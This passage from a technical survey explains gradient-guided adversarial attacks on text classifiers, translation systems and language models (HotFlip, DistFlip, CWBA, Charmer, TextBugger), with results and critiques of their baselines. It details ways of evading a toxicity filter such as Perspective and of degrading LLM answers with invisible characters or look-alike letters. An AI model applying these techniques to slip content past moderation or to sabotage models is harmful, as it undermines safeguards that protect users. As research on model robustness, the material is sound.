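In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the straight-line assumption directly on image classifiers. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at the edges, and their method finds every point where a given line crosses from one piece into another. They compared the line from an image to its FGSM version with lines of the same length in random directions. If the strictest form of the linear explanation of adversarial examples were true, the image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece.

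They found many crossings instead, and more of them in the FGSM direction than in random ones. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random-direction crossings was 1.36. Many pieces would matter little if they had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%.

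This seems to contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that the linear part of the change in loss outweighed the rest. Both results can be true, because the change in loss depends only on the gradient's component along the step, which may stay fairly steady while the other components vary. The variation is still a reason for caution with text, because a flip is a much larger move than an FGSM step and an attacker picks it by the same gradient.

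Choosing the maximum also adds a bias, because the highest of a million estimates with random errors is likely to be an overestimate. Running the model on a shortlist removes that bias from the final choice.

Recent experiments on transformers show that gradient-guided replacement works, but not how much of its effect comes from the gradient. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered passages from Wikipedia and measured the loss of four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. They chose positions at random, took the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increases in loss at each position, ran the model with each token, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. As a control, they put a random token in each position that the attack had changed. The gradient-guided replacements disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models.

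However, the comparison is uneven because the attack had 50 attempts at each position and the control had one. Fifty random tokens, tested in the same way, would also have beaten a single random token. The right control for judging the gradient's ranking would have been a shortlist of random tokens, which Chan and colleagues don't report. Random replacements aren't harmless either. In a separate test, replacing 30% of the tokens at random raised GPT-2's average loss per token from 3.9 to 8.6.

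Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, used gradient-guided replacement to study a model rather than attack it. They searched for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, to find out what the feature represents. When they tried GCG, its success depended strongly on the starting prompt. Prompts optimised in parallel often ended with very different losses, whereas Wallace and colleagues' restarts ended with similar ones.

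Cardoso and colleagues describe the task as highly prone to local minima, where no single replacement improves the prompt. Even a perfect ranking of single replacements would be useless there, and finding a better prompt requires changing several tokens together or starting from a different prompt.

Cardoso and colleagues therefore use the gradient for only part of the search. Their method starts with several separate beam searches, then chooses with equal probability between replacements based on the gradient and replacements that the language model itself predicts as likely at that point in the text. The method activated the chosen features more strongly than GCG did across the layers and feature types they tested.

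## Replacing characters

Characters are an attractive target because a misspelled word usually leaves a sentence readable, while a different word often changes its meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for models that read text one character at a time. Its basic edit is the flip, which replaces one character with another, but it can also add and drop letters, as people do when they mistype.

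### Insertions and deletions as chains of flips

HotFlip represents each word with a fixed number of character positions and fills the unused ones with padding symbols. Inserting a letter moves only the later letters of that word, each one place to the right, so an attacker can describe the insertion as a series of flips within the word.

For example, inserting a T into "you" to make "yoTu" takes two flips. The third position changes from u to T, and the fourth changes from padding to u. The estimated gain in loss is the sum of the gains of the two flips:

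(g₃ for T − g₃ for u) + (g₄ for u − g₄ for padding)

Deletion works the same way, except that the letters move to the left. Turning "actor" into "actr" also takes two flips, while turning "lowered" into "owered" takes seven, because every remaining letter moves. The gradient at the original text contains all the terms needed, so the attacker can score flips, insertions and deletions after a single backward pass.

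A chain of seven flips adds up seven gains, so its total can easily be larger than that of a single flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide each total by the length of the change vector. A chain of N flips changes 2N input numbers by 1 each, so its Euclidean length is √(2N), and the score is

(sum of the N gains) / √(2N)

Suppose a single flip has an estimated gain of 0.6 and an insertion that takes four flips has an estimated gain of 1.0. The scores are 0.6/√2 = 0.42 and 1.0/√8 = 0.35, so the attacker chooses the flip. The score estimates how much the loss rises per unit of distance, rather than the total gain. It is unclear which quantity is better for choosing an edit. In their later work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues tried two ways of dividing by the size of the change and found that it made little difference.

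The linear estimate may be less reliable for insertions than for flips. A convolutional filter responds to a pattern of letters wherever it occurs in a word, so moving "owered" one place to the left should leave much of the filter's output unchanged. But the estimate treats every moved letter as a replacement.

HotFlip also tries to protect the meaning of the text by allowing an edit only if the altered word isn't in the vocabulary. This prevents edits like one described in the translation paper, which changes the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked). A translation system would then write "nude", which would be a correct translation of the new word. The disadvantage for the attacker is that a spelling checker with the same vocabulary would flag every altered word.

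### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a CharCNN-LSTM, a network that turns the characters of each word into a vector with convolutional filters, then processes the vectors in order with recurrent layers. They trained the network on AG's News, a collection of 120,000 training and 7,600 test texts divided equally among World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology.

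The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters and used a beam width of ten. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier assigned a wrong class at least a chosen level of confidence. This requirement is sensible because, with four classes, a wrong class can rank first with little more than 25% confidence.

The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when the required confidence was 0.9. At a required confidence of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character text. Around 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

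Changing one letter was sometimes enough to change the classifier's prediction. It classified a report about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction to Science/Technology with 95% confidence. In a report on British politics, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the prediction from World with 75% confidence to Business with 94%. The first report was probably among the easier ones to attack, since the classifier's original confidence was low.

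An attacker who queried the classifier with random character changes, without using gradients, did much worse than the gradient-based attacker. This shows that the gradient is better than guessing, but random changes are a weak baseline. Later gradient-free methods choose edits carefully, and comparing them with gradient-based attacks gives a different result for subword models.

### Can people still read the texts?

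Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 news texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered 300 of them so that it mislabelled each one. To find out whether the edits changed the meaning, they asked at least three crowd workers to assign each of the 600 texts to one of the four classes.

The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points. They could therefore still generally identify a news report's topic after the attack. However, someone can recognise a report as business news without understanding every sentence, so the test only indirectly supports the claim that the edits rarely change a sentence's meaning. It also didn't measure whether the workers noticed the typos, though one like "oBposition" would be hard to miss.

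### Why one letter has such a large effect

Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at the vector that the network computes for a word before and after an edit, and listed the vocabulary words with the most similar vectors. In the examples they printed, the original word was no longer among the five nearest:

| Edit | Nearest words after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| past → pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
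| talk → taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local → loral | moral, Moral, morals, coral |
| you → yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| lowered → owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

A person who sees "loral" in a news report will probably guess "local" from the context, but the network's vector for "loral" resembles its vector for "moral".

Their explanation is that a word-level model gives every word outside its embedding table the same vector, while a character model computes a vector for any string of letters, including strings that nobody has ever written. The character model's vectors therefore fill the space much more densely, and a small change in spelling can easily produce a vector close to that of a different word.

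This explanation is plausible, but they support it only with selected examples. Filter size may also contribute. Each filter in their model spans six characters, so changing one letter of a five-letter word affects every filter that covers the word.

The known-word rule works only for words in its vocabulary. One example turns "ships" into "hips", an ordinary English word, so either the vocabulary didn't include "hips" or the researchers didn't apply the rule to these examples.

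### Changing a translation

A translation system can make more kinds of error than a classifier, which can only choose a wrong class, and some of these errors are much more harmful than others. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention a man whom the Israeli police wrongly arrested in 2017 after Facebook's system translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The researchers attacked systems that translate German, French and Czech into English, which they had trained on TED talk transcripts. Like the news classifier, these systems read characters and combine convolutional and recurrent layers. The attacks could also swap two neighbouring letters, in addition to HotFlip's three edits.

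They first tried to make the translation worse by editing every word once. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match a reference translation. The unattacked French system scored about 37.5. Flips chosen with the gradient reduced the score to 4.27, and random flips to 6.98. For swaps in German and Czech, random choices did slightly more damage than gradient-based ones. With an error in every word, the translation is very poor whichever letters the attacker picks, so this experiment is a weak test of the gradient's value.

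The researchers argued that attacks with a specific goal are a better test, and tried two. In what they call a controlled attack, the attacker removes a chosen word from the translation and tries to leave the rest alone. A perfect result would be the original translation with an unknown-word marker in that word's place. The researchers compare the real result with this ideal by computing

BLEU(original translation, attacked translation) / BLEU(original translation, ideal result)

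and count the attack as successful if the ratio is at least some threshold α. The word must also have disappeared, since a translation that hasn't changed at all would have a ratio above 1.

With greedy search and a budget of 20% of the characters, the gradient made these attacks much more efficient:

| Source language | Characters changed, with gradient | Characters changed, at random | Queries, with gradient | Queries, at random |
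| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The numbers of changed characters are averages over all attacks that removed the word, regardless of the quality of the rest of the translation. The gradient-based attacker also had a higher success rate at the thresholds tested. However, the two methods took about the same time, because the time the gradient-based attacker saved on queries was spent on backward passes and sorting the gradients.

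In one example, changing the German "verdammt" (damn) to "öberdammt" removed the swear word from the English translation. The rest of the translation also changed, and the ratio was only 0.52.

In a targeted attack, the attacker must also put a new word in place of the old one. Most of the vocabulary's 49,000 or more English words are infeasible as replacements, so the researchers chose words to which the system already assigned a high probability at that point. They used a beam of five. In one example, changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" changed the translation from "feminist" to "ruin" and left the rest intact.

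These attacks succeeded much less often than controlled ones, although the gradient still helped a lot. The success rate for inserting the hundredth most likely word was less than a tenth of the rate for inserting the second most likely. Inserting the hundredth could also require so many edits that the source word became unreadable. For example, the attacker turned "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" to change "competition" to "throwaway".

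A later beam search ranked partial solutions by their measured loss plus the estimated gain of the next edit. This worked better than HotFlip's original method, which added up the estimated gains of all the edits.

They also checked how well the gradient predicts the rise in loss. For every German test sentence, they made the flip with the highest estimated rise in each word, then compared the estimated rise for the sentence with the actual one. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is moderate agreement, and it may overstate the estimate's accuracy because both quantities are sums over the words of a sentence, so long sentences tend to score high on both. The comparison also doesn't directly test how well the gradient identifies the best of many flips in the same sentence, which is what an attacker needs to know.

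### A network that imitates HotFlip

HotFlip starts from scratch on every text. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to predict the flips HotFlip would make. Once trained, this network needs no gradient from the model under attack, so an attacker can also use it against a model whose parameters are secret.

The researchers first trained a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on each of 13,815 toxic sentences until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 15%. For every flip, they recorded the sentence before the flip, the position of the flip and the new character. They trained a recurrent network on 46,000 to 64,000 such records, depending on the version, to choose a position and a new character.

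The imitator is called DistFlip. Its best version learned from HotFlip+, a slower variant of HotFlip that uses the gradient to shortlist flips and then runs the classifier on them.

| Attack | Flips needed, all sentences | Flips needed, without the hardest 15% | Time per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
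| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | – |

The times are relative to DistFlip+, which took 12 milliseconds per flip on a graphics card of the time. DistFlip+ was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam and needed about as many flips. Most of the difference between greedy search and the wider beams comes from the hardest 15% of the sentences. These mostly repeat the same insult many times, so an attacker has to alter each occurrence.

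HotFlip+ needed fewer flips than HotFlip with a beam of ten, so running the model on a shortlist paid off here too.

Gil and colleagues then used DistFlip+ against Perspective, Google's service for rating the toxicity of comments, without access to its parameters. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer classified them as toxic, which took an average of five flips, and then submitted them to Perspective. The average toxicity score dropped from 0.9 to 0.67. For 42% of the comments, the label changed from toxic to either non-toxic or uncertain (a score between 0.3 and 0.7).

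In a separate test, human judges called 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. The edits were easy to see, but readers could still recognize the insult. In one case, Perspective's score for a comment fell from 0.93 to 0.22 after "sucks" became "xuxks".

### What changes with subword models

The models described so far read individual characters, which almost none of today's language models do. A subword model has no gradient for a single letter. A typo can also change how the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, divides a word, so a misspelling such as "bosfon" can turn one token into three.

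The attacker might treat the edit as a chain of flips, as HotFlip does with insertions. In HotFlip, the chain stops at the end of the word. In a subword model, two extra tokens shift every later token by two positions, so the chain would run to the end of the text, and its estimated gain would consist largely of terms for tokens that have moved but not changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that character edits tend to change the length of the token sequence, and that editing tokens directly avoids this problem.

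Character edits that look small to a reader can also be large changes for the model. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) compares sentence embeddings before and after different edits. Most whole-word replacements left the embedding close to the clean sentence's, while many character edits moved it further away. The main cause is edits that break a token, such as deleting a letter. Changing a word from lower to upper case typically keeps it as a single token and the embedding nearby. The linear estimate is therefore likely to be poor for edits that break a token.

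*Antares-Smaug* (2026) links the damage to the number of tokens. In tests of three models under 16 kinds of alteration, the share of correct answers lost rose closely with the growth in token count, with Spearman correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. For one of the models, the losses included:

| Alteration | Correct answers lost |
| --- | --- |
| An invisible zero-width space after every character | 72% |
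| Full-width letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| A control character that reverses the reading direction | 2.6% |

The correlation doesn't prove that splitting words into more tokens causes the errors. Altering every letter produces more tokens than altering a tenth of them, but it also removes more of the original text. The first row still shows that an alteration readers can't see can make a model get most of its previously correct answers wrong. None of these alterations requires a gradient or any knowledge of the model.

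### Using the gradient to choose the word

A subword model still provides a gradient for each token, which an attacker can use to choose where to make a typo, if not which typo to make. Liu and colleagues use it to make both choices in CWBA, their 2022 attack on BERT and similar models. CWBA ranks words by the size of their gradients, then splits each selected word into a beginning, a middle and an end, even if the tokenizer would normally keep it whole. It then replaces only the middle, using another subword.

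To choose this subword, the attack temporarily replaces the middle with a weighted mixture of all subwords in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights by following the gradient. The Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds randomness, helps the attacker get from the mixture to a single subword. The loss also penalizes replacements that look different from the original or have a different length, which leads to edits such as "econ0my".

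On AG's News, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%. DeepWordBug, which alters characters without using a gradient, reduced it to 23.7%. When Liu and colleagues chose the words at random but kept the rest of their method, accuracy under attack was 54.2%, which shows that the gradient is good at finding the words that matter.

The artificial split is a weak point because the model's own tokenizer may split the finished text differently. This happened for 31.2% of the altered words. Liu and colleagues put the resulting failures at only 3% in one passage and 35% in another. The 3% appears to be a share of the affected words, and the 35% a share of the failed attacks. Either way, most of the altered words still had their intended effect.

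People had more trouble with these texts than with HotFlip's. The accuracy of three human judges fell from 90.3% to 80.8% on AG's News, where the attack changed 17.3 characters on average.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, use the gradient only to choose words, and leave the typo to chance. They attack language models that answer questions by reasoning step by step. Their loss is low when the model is likely to reply that it can't answer the question. One round of the attack works as follows:

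1. Compute the gradient and list the words with the largest values.
2. Pick one of these words at random, then a letter in it, then a common typing error: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. Repeat this until there is a batch of altered questions.
4. Run the model on all of them and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The refusal is only a convenient target, and the researchers judge the attack by how many questions the model gets wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% after one edit, 27.1% after four and 19.2% after eight. By comparison, four random typos reduced it to 39.2%.

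Gan and colleagues' result doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution because the attack gets many attempts and the random baseline gets only one, as in the comparison by Chan and colleagues.

Questions altered for Mistral-7B also made larger models less accurate. Four edits reduced the accuracy of Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters, from 68.5% to 57.9% on the same problems. The mid-2023 version of ChatGPT lost an average of 6.5 percentage points across three sets of questions. These models are several generations old, and the drop could be quite different for a current one.

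*Small Data, Big Noise* also describes a method that lists the single-character variants of a sentence and uses the gradient only to select one of them. The method is meant for training more robust models.

### Doing without the gradient

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, argue that an attacker doesn't need the gradient. Their method, Charmer, treats every possible edit as a replacement at one position, which is neater than HotFlip's chains. Charmer places an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Filling a slot inserts a character, and emptying a character's position deletes that character.

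A text of 200 characters has 401 positions in this form. With an alphabet of 70 characters plus the empty symbol, there are about 28,500 possible edits, which is too many to test at every step. Charmer narrows them down by running the model:

1. Put a space at each position in turn (or empty the position if it already holds one) and measure the loss. This takes 401 runs.
2. Keep the 20 positions where the loss is highest.
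3. Try every character at these positions, which takes another 1,420 runs, and keep the edit with the highest loss.
4. Repeat until the model errs or the budget runs out.

Charmer's loss is the margin between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class. Charmer runs the model about 1,800 times per edit, while HotFlip's greedy search needs one forward and one backward pass. But Charmer chooses edits by their actual effect on the loss, and it works with any tokenizer.

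Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared it with other attacks on a BERT model for AG's News:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Characters changed | Seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | No | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| CWBA | Yes | 86.7% | 15.7 | 174.2 |
| Charmer, gradient version | Yes | 86.9% | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Charmer, one position per step | No | 95.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
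| Charmer | No | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The time for CWBA is surprising because Liu and colleagues report only 6.1 queries per text. That number can't include the 300 gradient steps that each search uses to adjust the mixture. Counting queries can therefore make a gradient-based attack appear to need much less computation than it does.

The gradient version of Charmer mixes the embeddings of many altered sentences, adjusts the weights of the mixture, and picks the sentence with the largest weight. It was faster but less successful than standard Charmer on all five datasets, with the largest gap in success on a small inference task (72.6% against 97.0%). The result is evidence against optimising mixtures. It doesn't show whether a gradient could usefully shorten Charmer's list of positions, though Liu and colleagues' test with random words suggests that it could.

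Charmer also works on language models that classify text in response to a prompt. On Llama 2-Chat 7B, the faster version succeeded on 93.5% to 97.1% of the texts in three tasks, with fewer than three edits on average. But the altered texts don't transfer well to other models. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this, the highest success rate was 55.5%, and the highest on AG's News was 9.8%. An attacker who can't query the intended model many times would probably do better with another method.

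Charmer needs class probabilities, which commercial services may not provide. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts older attacks to work without these probabilities by asking the language model to state its confidence and using that figure instead.

### Spelling correction as a defence

Most of these attacks produce misspellings, so an obvious defence is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a neural spelling corrector and a method that maps similar spellings to the same code. Earlier tests of both defences had assumed that the attacker would not alter the first or last letter of a word, alter a word twice, change words of fewer than four letters, or use anything except lowercase English letters.

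When Charmer followed all the rules, it succeeded on just 0.96% of the movie reviews against the code-based defence. Dropping only the rule about lowercase letters raised its success rate to 98.09%. Without any of the rules, its success rate was 100% against both defences.

The rules describe typos that leave each word recognisable, but a real attacker has no reason to follow them. One unreadable word may not matter if the sentence is still clear. The attacker can also split a word with a space, so that a corrector has to repair two fragments instead of one misspelling.

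Nearly all of this evidence comes from English and other alphabetic languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that researchers have barely explored how such attacks apply to languages with several writing systems. People who type Japanese make mistakes that a list of neighbouring keys doesn't cover, such as choosing the wrong conversion from phonetic input or leaving out the mark that distinguishes one consonant from another.

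## Replacing words in a single text

Attacks that replace whole words are older than HotFlip. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a movie review classifier by replacing one word at a time. Replacing whole words leaves no misspellings for a spelling checker to find. However, a new word can change what the text means, in which case the model's new answer may be correct.

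### Unfolding a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and keeps a state, which it updates after each word. If the state and each word were single numbers, the update could be

hₜ = φ(w·hₜ₋₁ + v·xₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the state after word t, xₜ is the word, w, v and b are learned numbers, and φ is a fixed curve such as tanh. The state feeds back into the unit that produced it, so a diagram of the network contains a loop, and backpropagation can't work through a loop directly. The remedy is to unfold the loop by drawing one copy of the unit for every word. For three words, this gives

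h₃ = φ(w·φ(w·φ(w·h₀ + v·x₁ + b) + v·x₂ + b) + v·x₃ + b)

The chain rule now gives the effect of any word on the final state. For the first word it is

∂h₃/∂x₁ = φ′₃ · w · φ′₂ · w · φ′₁ · v

where φ′ₜ is the slope of φ at word t. Every additional word multiplies this rate by another slope and another w. If these products are usually below 1, the first words of a long text have almost no gradient, and an attacker would learn little about them. Papernot and colleagues attacked a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design with a memory cell that counteracts this fading. Their network also averages its states over the whole review before it classifies, which gives early words a more direct influence.

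The Jacobian is the table of all these rates, with a row for each input and a column for each output. For a classifier with two classes, the attacker needs only one column, since making one class less probable makes the other more probable. When the network produces a sequence, the attacker can use the other columns to find inputs that strongly affect one step of the output and hardly affect the rest. Papernot and colleagues illustrated this on synthetic sequences of numbers but left a quantitative test for later.

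The paper also presents FGSM, which works on recurrent networks as long as their inputs are continuous. Word embeddings come from a finite table, so the paper bases its text attack on the Jacobian instead. The two methods differ little in practice, since both use backpropagation to find how the input affects the model. FGSM differentiates the loss, while the Jacobian contains the derivatives of the outputs.

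### Matching the signs

The Jacobian shows in which direction each number of a word's embedding should move to make the current class less probable. The dictionary contains 10,000 common words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers, and it is unlikely that any of them differs from the present word in exactly the right direction on all 128. The attack therefore settles for the closest match:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the review.
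2. Select a word in the review.
3. For every word in the dictionary, compare the signs of its embedding difference with the required signs, and insert the word that matches best.
4. Move on to another word until the predicted class changes.

The published algorithm doesn't specify how to select the word in step 2. It also uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, although each replacement changes the gradients at the other positions. An attacker who started with the most influential words and recomputed the Jacobian after each change would probably need fewer replacements.

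Even so, the attack made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews. It changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. The researchers had trained the network on these same reviews, and it classified them all correctly before the attack. On 500 reviews it hadn't seen, its accuracy was only 78.21% without any attack. Such a large gap means the network had partly memorised its training data, so the average of 9.18 words might not hold for new reviews.

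The attack can make texts ungrammatical. In a negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", it changed "I" to "Excellent". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film. Papernot and colleagues left the grammar of the altered texts to future work.

### Moving a word and taking its nearest neighbour

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, followed the image attack more closely. They applied FGSM to the embeddings of all the words in a text, then replaced each shifted vector with the nearest word in the embedding table. This last step projects a point between words back onto the set of real words. Their table had about 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each, so they used an approximate search for the nearest word.

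They attacked convolutional classifiers of movie reviews (IMDB) and of Reuters news in two or five categories, and measured accuracy both before and after the projection:

| Texts | No attack | FGSM, before projection | After, ε = 0.25 | After, ε = 0.30 | After, ε = 0.35 | After, ε = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB reviews | 87.87% | 12.13% | 67.70% | 40.74% | 19.90% | 13.34% |
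| Reuters, two categories | 98.54% | 1.46% | 96.80% | 91.10% | 79.28% | 64.95% |
| Reuters, five categories | 87.01% | 11.28% | 84.62% | 79.49% | 71.62% | 58.80% |

The figures before projection are the same for all four values of ε. In the first two rows, they also equal the share of texts that the model got wrong without an attack. This suggests that the FGSM step reversed every prediction, even correcting the wrong ones. The gradient was therefore as damaging as it could be, and any loss in the attack's effectiveness came from the projection.

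A shifted vector becomes a new word only if it passes the halfway point towards that word. In text, ε therefore has to be large enough to get from one word to another, whereas someone attacking an image would increase it only as far as needed to change the prediction.

Gong and colleagues judged that the best texts came from DeepFool, another image attack, which looks for the shortest path across the boundary between two classes. The attack had to go far beyond the boundary for the classification to still change after the projection. It then reduced accuracy on the five news categories to as low as 14.02%. In one review, it changed the classification by replacing "cliché" with "TahitiNut".

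They measured the quality of the texts with Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance that the embeddings of one text must travel to become those of the other. The examples cast doubt on this measure. The edit to "TahitiNut" has a distance of 0.0317. An edit that changed a reviewer's rating from "4/10" to "7/10" has a distance of only 0.0089, although it contradicts the reviewer's opinion and the nonsense word does not. The FGSM version of a business report changed 20% of the words, including one change that moved a closing date from July 31 to July 29.

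### Three rules on one example

Sign matching, projection and the linear estimate can each select a different word. Suppose that the current word has the embedding (0, 0) and that the gradient of the loss there is (2, −1). There are three candidates:

| Word | Embedding | Signs that match (+, −) | Distance from (1, −0.5) | Linear estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current word | (0, 0) | – | 1.12 | 0 |
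| A | (0.1, −0.1) | 2 of 2 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| B | (3, 0.5) | 1 of 2 | 2.24 | 5.5 |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 of 2 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

Papernot and colleagues' rule picks A, the only word that differs from the current one in the right direction on both numbers, regardless of how small the difference is. If the attacker takes a step of 0.5 times the gradient and arrives at (1, −0.5), projection picks C, the nearest word. The linear estimate, which multiplies each embedding difference by the gradient as in HotFlip, picks B.

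The result of projection depends on the step. With a step of 0.02 times the gradient, the attacker reaches (0.04, −0.02), where the nearest word is still the current one, so the text doesn't change. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so with ε = 0.5 it would reach (0.5, −0.5), where the nearest word is A.

Projection and the linear estimate are in fact closely related. Let d be the difference between a candidate's embedding and the current one, h the gradient, and s the size of the step, so that the attacker moves by s·h. The squared distance from there to the candidate is

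|d|² − 2s(d · h) + s²|h|²

The last term is the same for every candidate. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising

(d · h) − |d|²/(2s)

The first part is the linear estimate, and the second is a penalty for distance that gets weaker as the step gets longer. In the example, the attacker keeps the current word if s is below about 0.03, switches to A if s is between about 0.03 and 0.29, to C if s is between about 0.29 and 1.11, and to B if s is larger. With a very long step, projection gives the same answer as the linear estimate.

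A penalty for distance makes sense because B's estimate is the least reliable. The gradient describes the loss near the current word, and B is 3.04 away, compared with 0.91 for C and 0.14 for A. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the error grows with the square of the distance, so it could be about 11 times as large for B as for C and over 450 times as large as for A. The linear estimate also tends to favour distant words, because doubling d doubles the score.

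B could still be the best choice, since its estimate would have to be 3.8 too high before C overtook it. An attacker can find out by running the model on all three.

### How projection performed against other attacks

In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) used FGSM with projection as a baseline for their own attack. TextBugger ranks words by the Jacobian and then tries five changes to each: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike or neighbouring character, and replacing the word with one that has a nearby embedding. It runs the model on all five and keeps the most damaging one.

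| Model | Reviews | Random changes | FGSM with projection | TextBugger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Rotten Tomatoes | 2.1% | 32.4% | 92.7% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 2.7% | 41.1% | 95.2% |
| Convolutional network | Rotten Tomatoes | 1.5% | 25.7% | 85.1% |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 1.3% | 36.2% | 90.5% |
| LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes | 1.8% | 25.0% | 80.2% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 0.8% | 31.5% | 86.7% |

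The percentages are success rates. Both gradient-based attacks changed between 4% and 11% of the words on average, so TextBugger's higher success rates didn't come from making many more changes. However, TextBugger had the advantage that it could test its changes on the model and use misspellings, which a word model usually treats as unknown words.

A linear approximation gives the right direction for logistic regression, but the rows for that model show that the baseline still failed on most reviews. This suggests that the step size and the projection caused the failures, as in Gong and colleagues' results.

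A later method avoids the search for neighbours by changing the representation of the whole text. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) used BERT to turn a news report into a vector, applied an FGSM step of 0.05, and used a second network to generate text from the result. They tested this on an LSTM classifier for AG's News. The attack succeeded on 28% of the sports reports and 15% of the world news reports, adding up the rates for the different wrong classes.

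The new texts read like news, but they aren't versions of the original reports. Even without an attack, the second network turned a report on sanctions against rebels in Burundi into one about Israeli troops in Gaza. Sooksatra and colleagues required only that the classifier assign the reconstruction to the same class as the original. An attacker who needs to get a particular message past a filter couldn't use this method.

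### Why the attacker must constrain meaning

Ebrahimi and colleagues show why word flips need constraints with the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie". The model should change its answer, so the replacement doesn't reveal an error.

Using the gradient makes the problem worse because attackers use it to find the words with the largest effect on the prediction, and in a good sentiment classifier those are the words that express sentiment. Even if the classifier never made a mistake, an unconstrained attacker could use its gradient to replace "good" with "bad" and count the changed prediction as a success.

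Choosing a word with a nearby embedding isn't enough to prevent this. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in the same contexts. Li and colleagues found that "better" could be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in one common type of embedding. They switched to GloVe embeddings and claimed that this guaranteed neighbours with similar meanings. But when Gong and colleagues replaced words with their GloVe neighbours, "4" became "7" and "June" became "July".

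### Removing, adding and replacing by rule

In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta (2017) used grammar in an early attempt to keep the text meaningful. They attacked a convolutional network whose input was the count of each word in a text. The gradient therefore contains one number per word, the rate at which the loss changes with that word's count. Removing one occurrence lowers the count by 1, so the estimated rise in loss is minus the gradient. This estimate is the word's contribution to the correct class.

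The attacker starts with the word that contributes most and works down the list until the predicted class changes. For each word, the rules are:

1. If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, remove it. A sentence usually stays grammatical without its adverbs.
2. Otherwise, take the candidate with the lowest contribution from a list made for this word. If the word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, put the candidate in front of it.
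3. In all other cases, replace the word with the candidate.

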